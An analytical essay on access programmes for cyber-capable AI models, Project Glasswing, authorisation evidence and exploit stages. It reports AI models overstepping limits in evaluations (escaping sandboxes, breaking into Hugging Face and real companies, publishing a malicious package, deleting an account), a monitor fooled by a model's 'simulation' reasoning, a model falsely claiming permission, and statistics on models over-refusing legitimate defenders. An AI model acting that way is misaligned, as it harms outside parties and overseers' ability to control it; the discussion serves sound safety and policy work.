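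Identity checks reduce users' privacy. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported that a policy change effective from 8 July lets Anthropic require ID documents and selfies from some users. The data can include facial geometry templates (measurements of a person's face). Biometric Update noted that the policy does not explain the "certain circumstances" in which Anthropic may make these requests.

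Anthropic responds that Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps the data, and its contracts allow partners to use it only for verification and fraud prevention. This is a fair answer to people who worry that Anthropic will use their photographs for something else, but a weaker one to people who fear a leak, because a stolen passport scan does the same damage whichever company lost it.

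For professionals, the stored conversations may be more sensitive than the passport. A red team's prompts can describe flaws that its employer has not fixed yet, and anyone who stole them could use them to plan an attack. But relaxing the filters is reasonable largely because conversations are monitored, since an identity check shows only who opened the account. Anthropic is working on a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That should remove much of the problem for large companies, but individuals will probably still have to accept retention.

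Checks also take time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although heavy demand is currently slowing those Red Team reviews. It gives no target for Specialized Access. Organisations that qualify for a lower tier can use that tier while they wait for a higher one. Even two days would probably have been too long for Hugging Face during its break-in.

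Companies with a security team can avoid this problem by applying before anything goes wrong, but a small hospital or water utility may have nobody who would think of it. OpenAI plans to reach such organisations through security vendors and other intermediaries, which seems more realistic than expecting each of them to apply.

Users can also lose access they already have. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. An independent researcher in the middle of an investigation would have had to stop or switch to another model.

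### Who is left out, and who decides

Neither company lets individuals apply for its higher tiers, however skilled they are. The rules for these tiers rely on an employer that can run background checks and control its staff's devices. An organisation is also easier to hold responsible. A researcher who works alone could register a company, but to get Red Team Access from Anthropic, the company would need, for example, a CVE credit in its own name or a second certified tester.

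How much individuals lose depends on the company. Anthropic's lowest tier lets them validate vulnerabilities with its newest models, and validation is most of what they need for a convincing report. Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and it leaves the newest models as restricted as before. The complaint is therefore stronger against OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who more positively called the two tiers "a good first step".

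Some applicants fail for reasons that have little to do with their own conduct. Daybreak is not available in every region. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable because a government could use a cyber model offensively, but an honest security firm in an affected country can do nothing about them.

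OpenAI argues that cyber models should not be limited to a very small number of partners, because attackers will not wait. The same reasoning applies to skilled individuals.

A broader objection is that two private companies now decide who gets the best tools for defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It added that selective access also helps the companies make money from their models as they consider going public. The companies also have a conflict of interest, because both sell their own tools for finding vulnerabilities, Claude Security and Codex Security, and so can end up ruling on applications from competitors.

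OpenAI replies that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, and payment alone does not guarantee access. Anthropic has done better at setting clear criteria, because a testing firm can read Anthropic's list and predict fairly well whether it will qualify, whereas it can hardly predict how OpenAI will judge its ability to strengthen security for others.

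Both companies still keep a good deal of discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, although rejected applicants may reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or give detailed reasons for it. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed explanation would help an impostor pass the next check. An independent reviewer could examine disputed refusals without making those details public, and would also address the conflict of interest that arises when an applicant competes with the company.

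## The case for giving the strongest tools to selected defenders first

Identity checks control who may use a model that is already on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, keeping it off the market and giving it only to organisations it chose. The reasoning is that attackers will eventually have models that are just as good at finding flaws, but those models will be less useful to them if vendors have already fixed the most important software.

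Suppose a new model can find 500 serious flaws in a popular browser. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw, while the vendor has to fix all 500 and get users to install the updates. If the vendor gets the model four months earlier and fixes 450, an attacker who later runs the same model finds only 50 that still work on an up-to-date computer. The benefit is largest where many people rely on the same code, because one vendor's repair protects all of them.

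The plan depends on vendors repairing flaws faster than the capability spreads, and on nobody stealing the model in the meantime. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have comparable models, which they might release without safeguards. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model, according to a congressional letter published by Rep. Latta's office.

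Simon Willison, an independent developer, supported the limited release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre called it "responsible", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

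Partners used Mythos Preview mainly to search for flaws in their own code and the open-source code they depend on. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In FFmpeg, a video library that many programs use, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line that automated tests had run five million times. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

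Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and, according to Anthropic, considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. However, Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says Cloudflare warned that the model still produced many false positives for people to check, especially in C and C++.

Access widened in stages, and the US government had a growing say in who got it. In April the White House told Anthropic it opposed adding about 70 companies, The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

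On 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners and the government, Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

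Ten days later, the US government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. The order also covered Mythos 5, the newer restricted model, which Anthropic also switched off for everyone (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). On 27 June, Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the government would let more than 100 companies and institutions have Mythos 5. When Fable 5 returned to general use, only federally approved organisations based in the US could use Mythos 5, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. This excluded the foreign partners that Anthropic had just invited.

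In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members to Specialized Access, the tier for which it reviews applicants with the US government. Anthropic doesn't say in its description of these reviews whether officials can veto an applicant. The same change gave other vetted defenders access to the newest Mythos models. The first partners had a six-month lead over these defenders, counted from the announcement, and many had a lead several weeks longer because they had used the model beforehand.

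### The confidentiality terms

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Quartz reports that, according to Anthropic, the partners had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. These worries were reasonable while the flaws were unfixed, but the terms also prevented partners from warning others who ran the same software and had no access to the model.

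Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wanted a large utility or hospital to be able to tell smaller ones which flaws Mythos had exposed in software they all used, though he accepted that someone should vet the recipients. He also asked OpenAI to guarantee the same freedom to members of its trusted access programme.

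The revised terms let partners say that they belong to Glasswing, and let them share findings, tools and code at their own discretion with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners must still follow responsible-disclosure practice, which includes allowing time for a patch and withholding details that would help an attacker.

*Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from Rep. Gottheimer's office, presents the change as a response to his letter. But according to Quartz's dates, Anthropic had started informing partners the week before he sent it, so the letter probably added to existing pressure. Quartz also reports that findings from large US banks have reached community and regional banks outside the programme.

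### What changed in the partners' software

The most thorough evidence on Glasswing comes from a 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could join at any stage, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. They make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems, and had Chinese AI models to work with, but those models were weaker. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

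Mosk collected all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the firms whose products it affects. His main estimate covers October 2025 to September 2026 and uses this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month. Access equals 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model, and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that changed for all firms at once. β therefore measures how much more disclosures grew at Glasswing firms than at Chinese ones.

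Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which corresponds to a rise of about 120% in disclosed flaws. The average Glasswing firm had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, so this means about 36 more each month. The estimate is imprecise because only 13 firms had access, and a test suited to such small groups gives a range of roughly 40% to 240%.

High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the additional flaws were not just trivial ones. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing check on the online shop's invoice page, rose about as much as those that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. The firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds a month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so firms were not just clearing a backlog. Vendors fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings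 to them, as quickly as before.

The results on attacks are harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. This share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, but mostly because the Glasswing firms were publishing many more flaws. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. About 6.5 of the flaws that Glasswing firms published each month were exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

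Attackers were therefore not using most of the extra flaws. Mosk says that the head-start argument depends on this finding, but that the finding does not show the programme prevented any attacks. His data rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction. Attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview during these months, so the study cannot test whether they gain less from such a model once they have it.

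### How firm the estimate is

Mosk repeated the main estimate in several ways. Converted into percentages, the results vary a good deal:

| Version of the estimate | Change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main comparison with 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| Raw counts instead of logarithms | +211% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | +90% |
| Separate growth trend for Glasswing firms, data from 2024 | +99% |
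| Separate allowance for access to Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| Comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The method found no large effect when tested on a pretend launch in a year when nothing happened, which is reassuring. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm or adding Russian firms to the comparison barely changes the result.

The two smallest increases matter more for the head-start argument. Chinese firms could not use Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February, so some of the 120% probably comes from a model that any US company could buy. The 26 non-Chinese firms could buy it too, so the comparison with them is a better guide to what Mythos added. But Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. It therefore covers only two months of access, and the gap between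 Glasswing and Chinese firms widened over the summer. Mythos very likely helped its users find more flaws, but 120% is probably too high an estimate of its advantage over the public models.

The gains were also uneven. Google's monthly disclosures rose from 70 before the launch to 671 between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's stayed at about 9.

Mosk could not see which flaws firms had found but not yet disclosed, or whether users installed the patches. Chinese law also complicates the findings because it requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before there is a fix. If China had tightened these rules in April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found no sign of this. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, although he cannot rule out that the authorities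 held some back.

### Smaller organisations

The most common objection to Glasswing is that it protects companies that were already well defended. Small firms benefit when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product they use, but only if they install the update. *Policy Pulse* warned companies outside the programme to expect waves of patches on a timetable they do not control. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, so firms that update slowly may be worse off for a while. The online shop's own code gets no benefit, because no partner has a reason to examine it.

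Outside researchers may fill part of the gap for companies that Anthropic did not select. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Some of the decline may continue an earlier trend, but the researchers kept looking for flaws elsewhere.

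Anthropic's Claude Security product runs on its public models, and qualifying security teams can request the tools the company built for partners. StateScoop reported that Anthropic also set aside $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. Credits are less useful to a town that has nobody to check the findings and install the patches.

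Tech Brew reported in May that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering counterparts to Mythos to large organisations that had been left out, such as European banks. These alternatives weaken the complaint about exclusion, but they also mean the selected defenders' head start was already shrinking.

### Competition law and the choice of partners

Glasswing brings together competing companies. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that it could break antitrust law and needs oversight to keep it from becoming a front for an illegal cartel. According to *Policy Pulse*, the concern is that the way members share information and exclude everyone else may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute.

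A case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, according to a Lawfare article on whether AI companies could jointly pause development. Anthropic's decision about whom to supply is not an agreement among competitors. Singh's warning would be stronger if the partners decided together whom to admit, or used their meetings to discuss anything besides security. The May revision also helps Anthropic, because partners may now share what they learn with rivals outside the programme.

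Bruce Schneier objects to the way Anthropic chose the list. He called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on Schneier on Security. The publicity surely helped Anthropic, but Mosk's figures come from public records and show that partners found more flaws. Schneier's objection on principle is stronger. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, from the same site, argues that a technology this powerful "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators".

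Anthropic partly agrees, and suggested at the launch that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually run such projects. So far the US government has taken on part of that role, which makes the choice of defenders less private but brings in national interests. The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, was among the early users. Anthropic did not name the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot check whether they meet its standard.

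## Where reviewing code ends and attacking a system begins

Supporters of open audits, identity checks and selective release all need a way to tell defensive review from attack. The usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI use the owner's permission to distinguish the two, while their filters use the kind of work requested. These tests can produce different results because a hired tester and a thief go through the same steps.

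### One flaw in five stages

Suppose the online shop lets customers attach a photo when they return an item, and the library that opens the photos has a memory error. A badly formed picture makes it write data past the end of the space reserved for it. An AI system could take this flaw through five stages:

1. Spotting it. The audit reports that a function copies picture data without checking its length. The developer can often add the check straight away, without proving that the flaw is dangerous. An attacker gets only a lead, and has to sort it from many others that come to nothing.
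2. Explaining it. The AI works out which pictures trigger the error, which versions of the library have it and how bad the damage could be. The developer can now judge how urgent the repair is and look for the same mistake elsewhere. An attacker learns whether the flaw is worth more effort.
3. Reproducing it in isolation. A test picture crashes a copy of the shop on a computer with no connection to the real one. This rules out a false alarm and gives the developer a test that the repaired version must pass. It saves an attacker from chasing false alarms too, and a picture that crashes the copy may also crash the real shop.
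4. Building a reliable exploit. The picture now makes the server run commands of the sender's choosing, nearly every time. The developer gains less here, because the repair is still the same missing check, although a working exploit can persuade a doubtful vendor or show whether the shop's alarms go off. An attacker gains a great deal. The same picture works on every shop that has not updated the library, and people who could never have made it can buy it.
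5. Running it against a live system. The owner learns whether the real firewall and settings stop the attack, which a copy may not show. An intruder gets the customers' data.

The work gradually becomes more useful to attackers relative to defenders, most sharply between triggering a crash and building a reliable exploit. A filter could reasonably block work beyond that point. Permission matters most at the last stage, because the work can then harm someone else's system.

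An attack on a simple flaw, such as the missing check on the shop's invoices, skips most of the stages. A rule that allows explanations but forbids exploits therefore protects fairly well against attacks that use memory errors, but hardly at all against those that use missing permission checks.

### How three levels of access answered

The comparison that OpenAI published in May 2026 illustrates where a company stops in practice. It consists of two requests about the React flaw, which the models did not have to discover because React's maintainers had announced it in December 2025 and a patch existed.

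The first request was for a proof of concept with the exploit and some documentation. Default GPT-5.5 limited its answer to explanation and detection. GPT-5.5 with trusted access built a deliberately vulnerable test server, wrote the exploit, ran it there and documented how to fix the flaw. The request was worded the same way both times, so only the user's level of access can explain the difference.

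GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined the second request, to run a harmless command through the exploit on a live web address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted it. In the published example, GPT-5.5-Cyber tried its attack program only on the test server.

Default access stopped before reproduction, trusted access stopped before the live system, and the special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had no fixed stopping point among the five stages. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a large gain in skill. So the ordinary model could probably have done the same work, but OpenAI chose where it should stop.

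A boundary between test and live systems is also easy to get around. Someone who has a working exploit for a test server can point it at another address without the model's help. Refusing to help attack the live system keeps the model from carrying out the break-in itself and stops people who can't adapt a short program, but others can still use the exploit there.

OpenAI chose these examples and published one answer to each, so they don't show how often the models behave this way. In its August test, Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to advanced requests, which suggests that the lower tier is usually stricter than the React example implies.

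### Whether finding and exploiting are separate skills

A laboratory could more easily support code review without enabling attacks if it could build a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. Opus 5 comes close, since it nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding crashes but is much worse at exploiting them.

The gap between vulnerability research and exploitation may not last, however. In Forescout's 2026 test, about the same share of models could build exploits as had managed basic vulnerability research a year earlier. If the two rounds are comparable, exploitation lags by only about a year.

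ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before July, the company's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the test's 898 tasks. This total counts every success by any model, so a single attempt at each task would produce far fewer correct answers. The test doesn't measure how well models find flaws, so the result can't show whether finding and exploiting flaws are separate skills, but it does suggest that laboratories can't count on their best models failing at exploitation.

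The July break-in at Hugging Face is stronger evidence about the most capable models. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) concluded that advanced models can find and exploit new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. For models this capable, the separation between reviewing code and attacking a system has to come from refusals, filters and access limits. Laboratories switch some of these off to measure what a model can do.

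### Tests that reached real systems

The five stages are based on the assumption that a person decides how far to go, but in 2026 several models went on to attack live systems that nobody had meant them to touch.

At OpenAI, the models were working on the ExploitGym test with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access. Their only network access was to an internal server for installing software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

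OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth incident, from January, in September. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. The prompt also set no limits on which systems the model could search.

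- Opus 4.7 could not solve its exercise, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it in four separate runs. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and, in one run, deleted a user's account.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
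- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's systems, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software, and broke into an outsider's machine.

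The first three attacks needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), the model exploited a flaw in an outside service. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Gemini models broke into three companies in May, again during an Irregular test, and reportedly took no information.

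Irregular was involved in all of these cases except OpenAI's, so they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than the number of companies suggests. But the UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5, after deliberately giving it internet access.

In October, Anthropic disclosed less severe cases, some on US government websites. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes models running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms they should not have and getting around restrictions on public data. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide.

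*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some of these actions happened during internal use. Anthropic had argued in September that the behaviour in the four earlier incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases did much less damage, but they make that argument less convincing.

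### Bad containment or bad judgement

Ross McKerchar argues in a Sophos post, *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, that these are mainly failures of containment and that long-standing security basics still decide the outcome. Anthropic took a similar view in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September it had changed its mind and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

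The change rests partly on an experiment with Mythos 5, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could tell real systems from simulated ones, but it mostly failed to do so while working on the task.

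McKerchar is right that a sealed sandbox would have prevented the Irregular cases. The September findings matter when a sandbox fails to contain the model, because an auditor can't count on the model to detect the failure and stop.

For audits, the most useful experiment concerns Opus 4.7, which acknowledged that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with different pieces of text added, and recorded how often the model acted against the company's site:

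| Text added to the replay | Any action on the real site | Changes, login bypasses or scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear statement about permission made a large one. Without prompting, Opus 4.7 raised ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always withdrew that answer when asked who had granted permission.

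### Isolation and network limits

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The testers should check this before every evaluation and have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

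An audit that stops at finding and explaining flaws can easily follow these rules, because the AI only has to read files. The rules are harder to follow when the AI has to reproduce a flaw, because the software has to run and often needs components from the internet. OpenAI's sandbox had an opening for this purpose, and the models got out through it. It is safer to install the components and close the connection before the AI starts work.

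The copy of the software also needs dummy passwords. The shop's real configuration file may contain the login for its live database, and an AI system trying to reproduce the invoice flaw could use that login. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside its exercise.

Monitoring is another safeguard, but it should cover actions and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught the same behaviour reliably.

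The ordinary filters on Fable 5 would also have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Filters therefore protect strangers from an honest user's AI as well as from criminals. Relaxing the filters for a verified red team removes some of that protection, and a developer who runs an open-weight model may have none, so both need a stricter sandbox than someone using a standard product.

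### Written scope and a way to stop

Anthropic now asks testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as part of a simulation. For the shop, the instructions should give the exact address of the test server and forbid contact with the live site, especially if the two names differ by only a few letters.

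Instructions lose their effect quickly, though. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When the model took three turns between the reminder and the harmful step, it stopped only 40% of the time. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a single paragraph about scope at the start would probably not have been enough. An audit harness could repeat the scope at every step, but the network settings still have to enforce it.

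Newer models do better, but those settings are still necessary. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of them, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

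Impossible tasks were a common trigger. Of the ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models discussed with each other during the Hugging Face incident, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Anthropic tells testers to confirm beforehand that an exercise has a solution. An auditor can't do this when reproducing a suspected flaw, because the aim is to find out whether the flaw exists.

The AI therefore needs a way to give up. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of finding its target offline. The equivalent in an audit is to accept "could not reproduce" as a finished result. Otherwise, an AI that fails on the test server may look for the live one, which its operator may not have permission to test.

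## What a claim of authorisation proves

A written scope sets out what an AI system may test, but it does not prove that the person who wrote it had the right to authorise the testing. Anyone can type "I am authorised to test this system", whether an online shop has hired them as a tester or they have stolen the shop's code. The statement also combines separate claims about who the user is, whether they have authority over the target, and whether the particular action is within the scope the owner agreed to.

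### Identity, authority and scope

Any of these facts can be true while the others are false. A bank accountant may pass an identity check with a real passport and then ask for help getting into the shop's website, although the shop has never heard of her. A volunteer who has run an open-source project under a pseudonym for ten years has full authority over it, although nobody knows his legal name. A tester with a genuine contract to attack the shop's website in the first week of June goes out of scope if he attacks the payroll server, or attacks the website again on 20 June.

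For a test to be authorised, the shop must have the right to approve an attack on the system, and someone at the shop with the power to decide must have given this tester permission. A junior developer who writes "go ahead" in a chat message probably doesn't have that power.

The three facts also differ in how long they last. A person's identity stays the same, so a provider can check a passport once and rely on the result for months. Authority depends on the target, so each new client requires new evidence. Any command could exceed the agreed scope, so scope can need checking each time. This helps explain why the access programmes examine applicants closely but mostly trust them to get permission for each test. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes the Daybreak tiers as meant for "explicitly authorized engagements", and in November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber for reproducing flaws in "an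 authorized test environment". Both phrases set a condition for the customer, but the model receives only text and files, which usually don't show whether the customer has met it.

### Ranking the evidence

Good evidence is easy for an honest user to produce and hard for an impostor. The table lists types of evidence roughly in order of how hard they are to fake, starting with the easiest.

| Evidence | Who the user is | Authority over the target | Action in scope | What an impostor needs |
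|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | No | No | No | One sentence |
| Copy of the source code | No | Hardly any | No | Any copy, even a public or stolen one |
| Signed statement of work, unconfirmed | Weak | Weak | Weak | A template and a copied signature |
| Company account | The employer, and often the person | Some, for the company's own systems | No | A stolen login or a front company |
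| Verified identity | Strong | No | No | A forged document or someone else's account |
| Control of a repository or domain | No | Good, but only for what the user controls | No | Access to the owner's account |
| Statement of work, confirmed with the client | Strong, if it names the tester | Strong | Strong | An accomplice at the client |
| Bounty programme's scope, read on the owner's site | No | Strong, for the listed systems | Strong | Control of the owner's site |

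Source code is near the top because so many people can have a copy without owning it. In the case that Mandiant investigated, thieves had the same repositories as the owner. Contractors, former employees and customers who license the source may also have copies, and anyone can download an open-source project. Nothing in a copy shows whether the person holding it owns the code, since the copyright notices and the record of past changes are copied too. Anthropic lets every user search source code for flaws partly because attackers are less likely to have the source. That is a reasonable assumption about users as a group, but it doesn't show whether a particular user is an attacker.

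A company account is better evidence, because the provider knows who pays for it and the company can usually identify which employee is using it. It supports a request to audit the company's own product, but gives much less support to a request to attack someone else's server. A criminal can also register a company. A verified identity ties the request to a person but doesn't show whether that person has permission or what the permission covers. Graham Helton, for example, got Opus 4.7 to produce ransomware after passing Anthropic's check.

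Control of a domain is easy to test. The provider gives the user a random code and asks them to put it in the domain's public settings or in a file on the website. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites to browsers, use the same method. But an intruder who has broken into the site or the agency that designed it could also pass. A repository check needs more care because anyone can upload stolen code to a new private repository and prove that they control it. The provider therefore has to check the original project and the user's role in it.

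A statement of work can support all three facts, since it names the tester, carries the client's signature and lists the systems, dates and methods. But a forger can produce a convincing PDF in minutes, so its value depends on whether someone calls the client on a number found outside the document. Anthropic accepts redacted statements from small testing firms. These show that a firm does this kind of work but, because the targets are blacked out, not that its next test is authorised.

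The published scope of a bounty programme is unusual because the owner gives permission without knowing who will use it. A researcher or an AI system can check on the owner's site whether the scope includes the address in question. The text has to come from that site because a user can add a line to a copy before pasting it into a prompt. The permission also comes with conditions, such as a ban on accessing other customers' data, and the owner can change the scope at any time.

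No single piece of evidence is enough to show that an attack on a live system is authorised. A reasonable minimum is a verified user plus either a statement of work that names the user and that the client has confirmed, or a published scope that covers the exact action. Reading code and explaining its flaws can require much less proof, because a mistake about the user does less harm. Requiring a confirmed contract before every code review would block ordinary programmers.

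### What models did when defenders stated their authority

The best data on how models treat such statements comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which researchers at Scale AI published in March 2026. They analysed 2,390 single prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend running systems against professional attackers. Every student was authorised, so the researchers count each refusal as a failure to help a legitimate defender. They tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

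The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether they contained any of 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit" and "payload", and whether they contained a sign of authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized".

| The prompt contains | Refused with it | Refused without it |
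|---|---|---|
| Offensive vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A sign of authorisation, among prompts with offensive vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

The first row gives the factor of 2.72. The other two rows are more surprising, because students who mentioned their authority got less help than those who didn't. Refusals were also most common for some of the most useful defensive work. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system, 34.3% of those to analyse malware and 22.7% of those to assess vulnerabilities, but none to read logs.

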